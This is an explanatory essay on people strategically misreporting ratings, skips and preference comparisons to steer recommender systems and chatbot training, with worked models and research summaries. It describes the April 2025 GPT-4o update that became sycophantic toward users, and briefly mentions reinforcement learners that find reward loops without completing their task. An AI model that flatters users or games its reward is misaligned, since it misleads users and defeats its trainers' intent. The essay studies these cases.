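# Strategic misreporting when people know their own labels steer an AI system

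## What self-supplied labels do and what counts as misreporting them

Many systems that pick songs, rank videos or write answers learn from self-supplied labels, which are the ratings, likes, comparisons, answers and stated preferences that people give about their own reactions or wishes. Someone who knows this can engage in strategic misreporting, which means giving a label that differs from her actual reaction or view in order to change what the system does or what she earns. For instance, a listener on a music service might skip a song she enjoys because she expects that playing it through would fill her next playlists with similar songs. The skip is a label because the service's software treats it as a rating of the song, and it is a misreport because she likes the song.

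*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same listener, who ignores a "guilty pleasure" for fear of being recommended too many songs like it. Listeners can also overstate how much they like a song. One person in the paper's survey hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping for more punk.

### From a skip to the next song

A music service is mostly a personalised system, where a person's labels mainly change what that person receives. Spotify says in a published outline of its system that searching, listening, skipping and saving all feed a "taste profile", which it regards as the most important input to its recommendations. A thumbs-down on a recommendation brings fewer items like it.

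*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a stylised model of how a system gets from a user's profile to the next song. The system stores each user and each item as a list of numbers, which represents a point in a shared space. In one common version, it multiplies the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the user's affinity for the item, and the system picks the item with the highest affinity next.

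In a simplified space with only two directions, ballads and punk, the listener sits at (0.6, 0.5), a pure ballad at (1, 0) and a pure punk song at (0, 1). (These numbers are invented, and real profiles have many more entries.) Her affinities are 0.6 for the ballad and 0.5 for the punk song, so she hears a ballad. She skips it, which gives the system a false label. If that one skip lowers her ballad number by 0.2, her affinities become 0.4 and 0.5, and she hears punk next. Her profile doesn't show that the label was false.

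The definition includes the word "mainly" because other people's labels also affect what a user is shown. When many users pick a certain search result, Spotify becomes more likely to show it to others who search for similar things. The company is also quite open about how labels steer its recommendations. Its *Taste Profile*, a test feature for paying subscribers, shows them how the service interprets their taste and lets them describe in words what they would like to change. Another control reduces the influence of a chosen track or playlist on future recommendations, so a listener who uses it can play her guilty pleasure to the end and has much less need for the false skip.

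### From many comparisons to one model

A pooled system combines many people's labels to set one behaviour for all of them. Chatbots are the main example, and they are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the stages. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these picks to fit a reward model, which learns from human comparisons or ratings how to score outputs. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

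The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, where r is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that a rater picks A is 73 per cent. If the scores are equal, it is 50 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse. If 73 raters out of 100 pick A, the best estimate of the gap is about 1.

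Now suppose that ten of those 73 think A is the better answer but pick B, because B has a political slant they would like to see in other answers too. This could work, because the reward model will also score answers that no rater has seen. The picks now split 63 to 37, and the estimated gap drops to 0.53. Training then enlarges the difference. In Rawat's ideal solution, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drift. If λ is 0.5 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A 88 per cent of the time with honest labels and 74 per cent with ten false ones. The change affects everyone who uses the model, including the ninety raters who reported what they thought.

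An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's labels into one decision, score or policy. Rawat stresses that fitting a single reward model to everyone's comparisons is already an aggregation rule, whether or not the developers thought of it that way.

Ordinary users' reactions can enter the same pipeline. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user of Meta's chatbot would leave a heart on a reply. They used it, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, and its tone became noticeably bubblier.

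In that work, a reply without a heart went into the training data as a zero, so a user who liked a reply but withheld the heart in effect gave it a negative label. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies received a heart, and the researchers raised that share to 10 per cent in the training set. This makes each heart count roughly a hundred times more, relative to replies without one, than it does in raw traffic. A false heart therefore has far more influence on training than a withheld one.

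Labels can also damage a pooled system without any misreporting. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Sincere ratings from users who liked agreeable replies would have been enough to cause this, so a bad outcome is poor evidence that anyone deliberately misreported.

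### Slips, inattention and second thoughts

A label can be wrong, or look wrong, for reasons other than strategy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest way to separate misreporting from honest error. It gives each labeller a true reward function and treats honest labels as random draws from the Bradley-Terry model with that function. A misreporting labeller draws from the model with a different function, chosen for its effect on the outcome. When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, an honest labeller picks the one she likes less 27% of the time, so only a pattern over many picks could reveal misreporting. The paper deliberately excludes labellers who flip individual labels afterwards, since some of them would only be correcting their own noise.

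Inattention can sometimes be detected from the answers themselves. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the emotions in social media posts and discarded any response that ticked both "neutral" and an emotion, because they took it to mean the annotator had not been paying attention. A careless answer has no purpose behind it, though someone who clicks at random to collect a fee sooner is harder to classify. A listener who likes a song in March and skips it in June because she is sick of it has told the truth both times. Someone who asks for documentaries and watches gossip may also be telling the truth. Cen and colleagues distinguish this conflict between ideals and behaviour from strategy.

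A useful test is whether the person would have given the same label if she thought it had no consequences. Cen and colleagues use a similar idea to define strategic users. Their naive user responds to the item alone, while their strategic user also considers what she believes the algorithm will do with her response. But this definition covers more than misreporting. A listener who learns that the algorithm uses likes, and so starts pressing the button for songs she really does like, is strategic in their sense without saying anything false. Counts of strategic users will therefore tend to overstate the number who misreport.

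### Labels that nobody can check

A label about one's own taste is an unverifiable report, meaning that nobody can check it against an independent fact, whereas anybody can check a volunteer's "dog" label by looking at the photograph. If a listener skips a song, a music service may have a record that she has played it forty times before. That makes the skip look suspicious, but only she knows whether she is tired of the song.

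When an external annotator labels somebody else's reaction, by contrast, researchers can at least check the label by asking that person what they felt. Li and colleagues had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had six strangers label each post again. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the majority verdicts of the strangers and of a set of language models scored between 0 and 0.45 against the users' own labels, depending on the emotion. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports a similar result for customer service chats, with an average of 0.21 on a related scale, Krippendorff's alpha.

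The size of the gap varies. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on outsiders' labels of emotional speech and tested them on the speakers' own. The models could not predict at all how agitated or calm speakers said they felt. For how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was, agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.6 to 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker.

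So a developer who replaced users with outside annotators would remove the users' motive to misreport but lose much of what only users know. The comparison also cannot expose a dishonest user. Li and colleagues treat the author's label as the gold standard, as they more or less have to, so if an author misdescribed her own feelings, they would count the mismatch as the annotators' mistake.

Employers can check only some of the labels that paid raters give chatbot answers. They can check a rater's judgment that an answer broke a written guideline, but not which of two harmless jokes the rater found funnier.

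### Where the motive comes from

The listener misreports because the label changes what she gets. She has a stake, meaning that she gains or loses from the system's resulting behaviour, apart from any payment for the report. If her misreport backfires, it mostly makes her own playlist worse.

In a pooled system, a label changes the output for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe labellers who slant their choices so that a language model reinforces narratives they favour. Each label is a small part of a large pool, which ought to weaken the temptation, but the possible reward, influence over everyone's output, is also larger, and a labeller with strong convictions may think it worth the trouble.

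Payment can also motivate misreporting, even in someone who doesn't care how the model behaves. Li and colleagues paid their annotators two dollars for eight to ten minutes' work and removed those who often contradicted themselves. A worker on those terms gains by being quick and looking consistent, and she can do both without reporting what she thinks. If the fee depends on agreeing with other raters, she has a reason to guess the popular answer.

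People can also coordinate their labels. Fans may like every track by a singer to get the tracks recommended to other listeners, or raters may agree on an answer in a private chat. A group can shift a result that no member could shift alone, and a safeguard that makes it pointless for one person to misreport may not work against a group.

A rater can have more than one of these motives. If she wants both the fee and a model that shares her politics, a payment for honesty has to outweigh her interest in the model's politics.

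### What it means for honesty to pay

In mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs procedures for self-interested participants, a procedure is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is in each respondent's interest under stated assumptions. A host who asks a guest "tea or coffee?" and pours whatever the guest names is using such a procedure, assuming the answer affects only that cup. But if the host remembers the answer and serves the same drink at every later visit, a guest who wants coffee today but usually prefers tea has a reason to say "tea". The listener with her skip button has the same kind of incentive to misreport.

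Strategyproofness, the strongest form of this requirement, means that no one gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two films is strategyproof because a voter who prefers the western can never help it win by voting for the comedy, however her friends vote. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the requirement to chatbots. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model she likes better by labelling from a false reward function, whatever labels the others supply. They also define a weaker version in which she can gain at most a small fixed amount.

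A set of reporting strategies is an equilibrium if no respondent can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two diners each receive a dollar if their ratings of a restaurant match. It is an equilibrium for both to always answer "good", since neither can gain by switching alone, but their ratings then carry no information about the food. Honest reporting may also be an equilibrium of this scheme. Proving that it is one therefore gives only weak assurance that respondents will be honest, because they may settle on a different equilibrium.

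### The views, and the facts that would decide between them

The simplest view is that people's own labels are honest. Boutilier and colleagues give this view a little support by describing content providers as more strategic than users. A contrary view is that users misreport even to a system that serves only them. For systems that pool many people's labels, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their labels are combined, and it recommends aggregation rules that are harder to manipulate. Other proposals reward honesty. The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out more common than respondents collectively predicted, and peer prediction scores each report on how well it predicts or matches another respondent's. Another view is that this behavior needs no remedy, because a user who skips a song to shape her playlist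 is using a control she is entitled to use.

People also disagree about which labels should count at all when a person's aspirational preferences (what she says she would ideally want to choose or be shown) conflict with her revealed preferences (what her actual choices suggest she wants).

Much of the disagreement is factual. Researchers can measure how many users adapt their labels and by how much, and can test whether people do better when a system follows their stated ideals or their behaviour. Proofs that truth-telling payments work rely on assumptions about how respondents behave, and experiments are needed to show whether real people behave that way. The hardest cases are respondents who care about the result or have colluded.

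## The view that people's own labels can be taken as honest

Most recommender systems, and most methods for training chatbots on human feedback, assume that a label depends on the item and the person's taste, and not on what the algorithm will do with the label. This is an exogeneity assumption, meaning that the labels come from outside the system and don't respond to it. The usual model of a rating is:

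rating = u · x + noise

Here u is the user's list of numbers, x is the item's, and u · x is the affinity between them. The formula has no term for the algorithm, so a strategic skip counts as ordinary evidence about taste.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes this formula, with a fixed u, as standard in contextual bandits, a family of algorithms that learn by trying out recommendations. The paper criticizes the fixed u because recommendations change people's tastes. This problem differs from misreporting, since a listener whose taste has changed can still label honestly. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes honest labels when it is applied to comparisons of chatbot answers, since it has no term for what a rater hopes the developer will do with her choice.

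Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model users who each pick an item, find out how much they value it and report that value as a rating. They openly assume that a user "has incentives to give honest feedback", because feedback improves her later recommendations. Users in the model arrive only once, so this reason comes from outside it. They also show that averages of honest ratings can mislead. The top-ranked item attracts people who don't like it that much, while only people who love the lower-ranked items choose them, so the best item's average suffers.

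### When the user gains from being understood

In a personalised system, a listener who misleads the service gets worse songs. Game theorists study such situations as cheap talk, in which one party knows something and sends a message about it, and the other party then acts. The message can't be checked and doesn't itself affect either party's payoff. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that full honesty is an equilibrium when their interests coincide. If the service believes the listener and wants what she wants, a true report gets her the best playlist available, so she can't do better by lying.

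People may report their tastes honestly even if they want something slightly different from what the system would choose, as an example adapted from Wolitzky shows. Suppose a music service would make 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 of a listener's playlist punk if it knew her taste. She always wants 3/16 more punk than the service would choose, perhaps because punk costs it more in royalties. If the service would choose 1/4 for her, she wants 7/16. An honest report gets her 4/16, which is 3/16 too little, while claiming 1/2 gets her 8/16, which is only 1/16 too much, so she exaggerates. If she wanted only 1/16 more than the service would choose, an honest report would get her 1/16 too little and exaggerating would get her 3/16 too much, so she would tell the truth.

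This tolerance depends on tastes coming in coarse steps. If tastes vary continuously, even a small constant bias rules out full honesty, though the reports still carry some information. With a bias of 1/20 and all tastes between 0 and 1 equally likely, by Wolitzky's formula, there are at most three distinct reports in equilibrium. They amount to "below 0.13", "0.13 to 0.47" and "above 0.47", so the service learns roughly how much punk she likes.

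One objection is that even when cheap talk has an honest equilibrium, it always has an uninformative one too, in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. This objection seems fairly weak for recommenders. A service that takes every skip literally responds in a fixed way, so a user who shares its aims does best by telling it the truth.

It is harder to be sure that a service and its users have the same interests. The service may want long listening sessions or cheap licences, and its users may want neither. Even shared interests may not ensure honest labels, because in some theoretical models users misreport to a system designed to please them.

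Cheap-talk theory also assumes that lying carries no direct penalty for the liar, such as a guilty conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this assumption as one extreme of a continuum. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders revealed less of the truth when their interests diverged from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but they consistently revealed more than it predicts. This slightly strengthens the case for honest labels, though I don't expect people to be as scrupulous about pressing a skip button as they are about sending a message to another person.

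### One label among many

The argument from shared interests is much weaker in a pooled system, because users' interests can conflict. The defence there is that each person's label is diluted by everyone else's. If one person gives a film five stars when she thinks it deserves one, she overstates her rating by 4 points, which raises the mean of 100,000 ratings by 0.00004. She has little reason to lie if doing so takes even a few seconds of thought.

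Chatbots can collect ratings from even more people. OpenAI's 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them rated a single reply, OpenAI would collect half a million ratings that week.

A larger pool of raters shrinks the effect of one lie, but not the effect of a motive to lie that many raters share. If 20,000 of the 100,000 raters each overstate by 4 points, the mean rises by 0.8. It would rise by the same amount in a pool of a hundred million if a fifth of the raters did this.

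A defender of this view can answer that each of those 20,000 people still gains almost nothing by lying, so self-interest alone shouldn't lead her to do it. That is a good reply if people calculate what they stand to gain. But millions of people vote in national elections that a single ballot almost never decides, and someone who rates an answer to support her side may not be calculating either. Exaggerations in opposite directions also cancel out, but only if the two camps are about equally large and equally determined.

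Misreporting is a bigger problem on rare topics. A chatbot may have millions of ratings overall but only a dozen on answers about a small town's planning dispute, and those dozen may come from the people with the strongest stake in it. Among 12 ratings, one overstatement of 4 points moves the mean by 0.33. A developer can cut this shift to about 0.06 by adding, say, 50 imaginary ratings at the overall average. But this also reduces the influence of honest raters, who may be the only people who know anything about the dispute. Some training methods can also give one strategic labeller much more influence than a simple mean does.

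### The effort of working out a useful lie

Most users don't know enough to benefit from lying. The listener who skips a ballad she likes to get punk has to guess how far one skip will lower her ballad score, whether the service will count the skip against the genre or the singer, and what it will play instead. If she guesses wrong, she misses the song and gains nothing.

Boutilier and colleagues expect that users will mostly not act strategically and will rarely reason about the system as a whole. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, implies that outside simple settings no procedure can make honesty best for everyone. But Boutilier and colleagues argue that in practice a useful misreport is hard to compute, requires information about other people and often changes the outcome little.

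Their expectation supports exogeneity less than it appears to, partly because of how they use the word "strategic". In one of their examples, a user picks a track she doesn't prefer so that the service will offer her other tracks by the same artist. If she believes that the service is acting in her interest, they count this as ordinary planning rather than strategic behaviour. Her choice is still a label that differs from her actual reaction, and a system that takes it literally will learn something false. They also list users who inflate ratings to promote a favourite artist, and users who answer questions about their tastes inaccurately to manipulate later recommendations.

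A misreport can be worth making even if it isn't optimal. Users can follow a crude rule like "skip anything you don't want more of" without knowing how the algorithm works, and a user who finds a trick that works can post it for others. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that services could reduce the temptation to misreport by letting users state their preferences directly and by explaining recommendations. That seems plausible for users who game the system only because they have no better way to control it.

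### Filtering out bad labels

A developer who accepts that some labels are bad may still hope to remove them statistically. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to do this for the side-by-side comparisons of two replies that ChatGPT occasionally shows its users. A company can't easily plant test questions among these comparisons, because users write their own prompts.

Cai and Li's idea is to draw the two replies from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better. Careful users should then pick A more often than careless ones. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and μ is the share of comparisons in which A's reply is the better one. The chance that a user picks A is:

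P(picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks A 90 per cent of the time, a user with η of 0.5 70 per cent, and a user who clicks at random 50 per cent. The method needs only each user's tally of picks, not the prompts or replies.

An expectation-maximisation algorithm starts from a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, calculates how attentive each user probably is given her picks, revises the guess to fit, and repeats until the estimates stabilise. The company has to know μ, at least roughly, because a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ at 1 and η at 0.2 would both pick A 60 per cent of the time. Cai and Li suggest that experts could estimate μ by labelling a few dozen examples.

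In their main experiments, they ranked 400 users by inferred attentiveness, dropped the bottom fifth and trained a model on the remaining comparisons. Filtering raised the rate at which the trained model beat its starting version in all eight settings they report, by 1 to 8 percentage points; in one typical case, the rate rose from 63 to 67 per cent. When both replies came from the same model, μ was 0.5, so the tallies carried no information about attentiveness and filtering did not help.

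Cai and Li simulated all 400 users with a reward model. "Attentive" users chose the reply the model scored higher, and the others chose at random. The same model was then used to judge the results. The experiments therefore show that the method can identify users who choose at random among simulated users who otherwise agree on what is good, which is a useful result about carelessness.

Strategic misreporting looks quite different from random clicking. Suppose μ is 0.9 and an attentive user labels 50 comparisons. If she labelled them all honestly, she would pick A about 45 times. But on three political questions she picks B against her own judgment, to push the chatbot towards her views. She now picks A about 42 times, which corresponds to an attentiveness of 0.85. A random clicker picks A 25 times on average, so the filter would normally drop the clicker and keep her.

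Strategic labels may do more damage than random ones. Random clicks pull a result towards 50 per cent but never across it. If 55 per cent of raters honestly prefer an answer and a fifth of all raters start clicking at random, its support falls to 54 per cent and it still wins. If instead a tenth of all raters agree to switch from that answer to its rival, its support falls to 45 per cent and it loses.

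Cai and Li propose letting a user's attentiveness vary with the prompt and the replies, which could expose a user who seems careful about everything except politics. But a user with a sincere minority opinion about politics would produce the same pattern. No one can verify her reported preference, so a filter strict enough to catch users who misreport strategically would also remove honest dissent.

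### The GPT-4o thumbs data

AI labs train on labels from ordinary users. In its first post on the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it teaches its models to behave. In a later, longer account, it defended these ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI believed that the ratings and the other training changes in April 2025 had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. Afterwards, OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

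The episode is not evidence of strategic lying, because neither post mentions users who misreported their reactions, and sincere ratings would have been enough to cause it. Adding more raters does not dilute a sincere bias that many of them share. An attentiveness filter would probably have kept the users who liked agreeable replies, since they may have read those replies carefully.

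## The view that users misreport even to a system that serves only them

A listener can sometimes get better songs by misreporting her tastes, even to a music service designed to please only her, because the service may draw the wrong conclusions from honest labels. The argument for honest labels in a personalised system is that misleading the service gets her worse songs, but this holds only if the service interprets honest labels correctly.

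Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give several reasons why users misreport. An algorithm may overreact, so that one click on a makeup video fills the feed with makeup. Its model of people may be too crude, for instance because it sorts them into a few types and a user fits none of them. It may also lack information that only the user has, such as whether she is shopping for everyday clothes or for a wedding. And the platform may want clicks, while the user wants videos she is glad to have watched. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep the feed from changing their tastes, although the platform gains more when they consume passively.

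### The cat video

In their 2024 paper on the music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues imagine a user who would enjoy a cat video but expects that a click on it would bring her nothing but cat videos afterwards. Suppose the video is worth 1 to her now and she will see ten more videos. A mixed feed is worth 0.8 per video to her, or 8 in total. Ten cat videos in a row would bore her, so they are worth only 0.36 each, or 3.6 in total. (These numbers are invented.)

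click: 1 + 3.6 = 4.6

ignore: 0 + 8 = 8

She ignores a cat video she would have enjoyed, and the platform records that she isn't interested in cats. Misreporting benefits a user whenever the improvement in later recommendations is worth more to them than what they give up now. In this example, she gives up 1 to gain 4.4.

Whether she clicks depends on her horizon, the number of recommendations she takes into account. A click gains her 1 now but makes each later video worth 0.44 less to her. She clicks if two videos are still to come, because she loses only 0.88 later, but not if there are three, because she would lose 1.32.

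It also depends on which of her actions she thinks the algorithm counts. If she thinks it counts only likes, she can watch the cat video to the end and loses nothing by withholding the like, but if she thinks it counts viewing time, she has to stop watching early.

### A game between one user and a platform

Cen and colleagues (2023) model the problem as a repeated game. The platform first commits to a way of choosing recommendations and a set of candidate user models. The user then picks a strategy, a rule for responding to each item. In every round, the platform recommends an item, the user responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each user model, and over time it settles on the models that best fit her behaviour.

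The naive user, who considers only the item in front of her, behaves the same way under every algorithm. The strategic user works out where the platform will settle under each possible strategy, then picks the strategy with the highest long-run payoff after subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. Her payoff counts only the recommendations she gets after the platform has settled, so the platform can't remove her motive by waiting a week before it uses her clicks. The 2024 version has a finite horizon, as in the cat example, and replaces the actual algorithm with the user's belief about it, which may be wrong.

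The 2023 paper illustrates the game with a film service that recognises only three types of user: people who click on horror, people who click on comedies and people who click on anything. Suppose the service has ten films of each genre, and a user enjoys six of the horror films and four of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror type, so the service classes her as someone who clicks on anything. It then recommends both genres equally, and she enjoys five recommendations in ten. If she never clicks on a comedy, she gets almost only horror and enjoys six in ten.

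A user choosing between horror and one other genre would gain nothing from misreporting if she enjoyed only horror, because honest clicks would already get her a horror feed. She would also gain nothing if she enjoyed the same share of each genre.

The platform benefits too, since its payoff comes from clicks and it now gets six in ten instead of five. Cen and colleagues prove that in this kind of example a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off than a naive one, as long as the platform does not change its algorithm. The same is true more generally when the platform and the user have identical payoffs. Her false labels convey the truth that a horror feed suits her better than a mixed one, which the three types gave her no honest way to express.

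### Reusing the data under another algorithm

The platform has a problem when it changes its algorithm. Its records show that she never clicks on comedies, but that is only true under the present algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter against swearing, which would remove five of the horror films she enjoys and the six comedies she doesn't. She would enjoy only one of the five remaining horror films, but all four remaining comedies.

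From the user's past clicks, the platform predicts that even a pure horror feed would now get only two clicks in ten. She would actually start clicking only on comedies, and once the platform had relearned her type, she would click on every recommendation. If the platform relied on its data, it would reject a filter that would have benefited them both.

I chose these numbers to make the error large, but Cen and colleagues prove that the error can be close to the largest possible even when the algorithm changes only slightly and the platform's models are detailed enough to describe almost any behaviour. This worst-case result shows that some combination of tastes and new algorithm produces such an error, but not how often a platform should expect one. With naive users, the error shrinks towards zero as the models become more detailed, provided the new algorithm treats similar users similarly.

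Some obvious fixes can backfire. If a platform measures how long people pause on each post instead of relying on likes, users who find out may start to control their scrolling. Adding user types can also backfire. Suppose the film service adds a type that matches the horror fan's clicks more closely but comes with a feed she dislikes. Her earlier level of misreporting now gets her that feed, so she has to misreport more heavily to avoid it, and the service may end up with fewer clicks than before.

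A platform can be strategyproof, meaning that users have no incentive to misreport, and still serve them badly. If it recommends only videos everyone hates, for example, users can do no better than to ignore them all. Cen and colleagues therefore call a platform trustworthy only if it is strategyproof and also gives honest users at least a certain payoff. They recommend offering a choice of algorithms, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one, and giving users an easy way to report poor recommendations.

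### Why users exaggerate what sets them apart

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, assume that the platform wants exactly what its users want, and find that users still misreport. Their model is a signalling game, in which people convey private information through actions that can lower their own payoff. The platform first commits to a recommendation policy. A new user then goes through a cold start, in which the platform shows her a mix of content and records what she consumes. Finally, it recommends one type of content based on that record. Each item she consumes is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't, and skipping an item is worth 0.

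In a "naive platform equilibrium", the platform chooses the best policy on the assumption that cold-start viewing simply reflects taste, and each user chooses the viewing that is best for her given that policy. It has been proved that, under fairly mild conditions, some users will misreport if they care enough about later recommendations.

A variant of their example shows who is worse off because of this. A service offers football, comedy and knitting videos. Football fans make up 95 per cent of its users and enjoy all the football, 90 per cent of the comedy and none of the knitting. The other 5 per cent, the knitters, enjoy 90 per cent of the comedy, 90 per cent of the knitting and none of the football. The cold start lasts one video on average, which is equally likely to be of each kind. Later recommendations count twice as much, so being recommended knitting then is worth 1.8 to a knitter,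 and football is worth nothing.

If a new user has watched no knitting, the service's best guess is that she is a football fan, because nearly everyone is. A football fan therefore gets football without doing anything. A knitter gets knitting only if a knitting video comes up and she watches it, which has a 26 per cent chance if she is honest. She dislikes one knitting video in ten, and if she watches those too, the chance rises to 28 per cent. Watching them lowers her payoff by 0.03 on average, but the better chance of getting knitting raises it by 0.04, so she watches them.

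The knitters misreport and still get football 72 per cent of the time, because the service favours the larger group when it can't tell which group a user belongs to. If it didn't personalise and recommended comedy to everyone, the knitters would enjoy 90 per cent of their recommendations instead of about 26 per cent, while football fans would drop from 100 to 90 per cent.

In the original example of Haupt and colleagues, the two groups are closer in size and minority users avoid mainstream content. Restated with the same three genres, the service now treats a user who watched nothing as a knitter, but one who watched only comedy as a football fan. Watching the comedies she likes gives a knitter 0.30 during the cold start, but it also creates a 19 per cent chance that she will have watched comedy and no knitting, and so lose the 1.8. The expected loss is about 0.35, which is more than the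 0.30 she gains, so she skips comedies she would have enjoyed.

The paper also says that minority users in this example watch minority content they dislike, but that doesn't follow from the policy it states. Its formula for the size of the minority gives more than half of all users, where a share somewhat above 40 per cent would fit. Neither mistake affects the conclusion that users avoid mainstream content.

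Users who exaggerate also harm others like them. If every knitter watches every knitting video, the service overestimates how much knitters like knitting and becomes less likely to recognise a knitter who sometimes skips those videos. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups of users, each user would do at least as well if the other members of their group were honest.

### Remedies for the cold start

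A platform that anticipates misreporting can always achieve at least as much total welfare as one that assumes users' viewing reflects their tastes. To do this, it has to know how tastes are distributed, but much of its data comes from users who already misreport. Haupt and colleagues suggest some measures that require less knowledge.

The platform could act as if minorities were larger than they are, for instance by duplicating their data before training its model. It would then show knitting to more knitters, but also to more football fans.

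The platform could also promise to ignore what people do with widely liked content, like an automatic incognito mode. Knitters could then watch comedy without fear of being recommended football, although the platform would lose some evidence and might make worse recommendations later. This seems the most direct remedy, but it only works if users know about the promise and trust it.

A platform can also redesign the cold start to show content that people enjoy and that helps tell the groups apart. These aims usually conflict, since a comedy that everyone likes does little to show which group a viewer belongs to.

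### When a misreport helps the system learn

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. A literal person simply acts on her preferences, while a pedagogic one chooses actions that teach the robot. For example, someone who doesn't mind walking on grass will use the grass and the pavement equally often, but if she wants to teach the robot that grass is fine, she will always walk on the grass. The robot can assume either kind of behaviour. Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings always rank as follows, though neighbouring ranks can tie:

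| Rank | Person | Robot's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaches | She is teaching |
| 2 | Teaches | She is literal |
| 3 | Is literal | She is literal |
| 4 | Is literal | She is teaching |

The horror fan who skips comedies she likes resembles a teacher whose pupil takes her literally. She and the film service both do better than if she had been honest. If the service tried to correct for strategy, it would risk the worst pairing, in which a user skips a film honestly and the service infers that she likes it.

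Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid where they lost points for stepping on certain colours of tile. Some of them knew that a learner would study their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. A robot that expected teaching inferred the penalised colours less accurately from people who weren't teaching than a literal robot, which didn't expect teaching, did from people who were teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected it did no better than the literal one, perhaps because people differ in how much they teach.

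These results favour taking labels literally even when some users steer. But the proof assumes that the person and the system share a goal, and that her teaching works at least as well as her literal behaviour would. It also covers only one person, so it leaves out the harm knitters do to one another. Even well-meant feedback can fail if the learner uses it in a way the teacher didn't expect. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes learners that find loops where they can collect reward forever without completing the task.

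### When users are wrong about the algorithm

The 2023 models by Cen and colleagues and by Haupt and colleagues assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works and care only about their own recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), however, reports a survey that also covered whether people interact with items to change what others see.

Users don't need much confidence in a theory to act on it. Suppose the user with the cat video thinks there is a probability p that one click will flood her feed with cats. Clicking is then worth 1 + 8 − 4.4p to her and ignoring is worth 8, so she ignores the video whenever p is above 0.23. If the algorithm in fact gives little weight to single clicks, she misses the video for nothing and the platform underestimates her interest in cats. She may never discover her mistake, because she would have to click to see that her feed barely changes.

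*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) tested how well people can work out what a feed algorithm does. The 1,250 participants each saw political posts ranked by one of 25 unexplained algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They predicted best when the algorithm followed a concept that they could readily think of, that formed a single idea, and that they applied in the same way as the algorithm. If any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to random. Complexity mattered less, since people could predict some rankings made by language models but not some based on simple word counts.

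Most large platforms rank posts by a mixture of likes, shares, comments, viewing time and other signals, which is hard to reduce to a single idea. This suggests that many users would struggle to plan an elaborate misreport. But participants were predicting how an algorithm ranks posts, not how their own clicks would change a feed. A crude rule may be enough for the second task. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people who understood a music recommender well could help to correct and personalise it.

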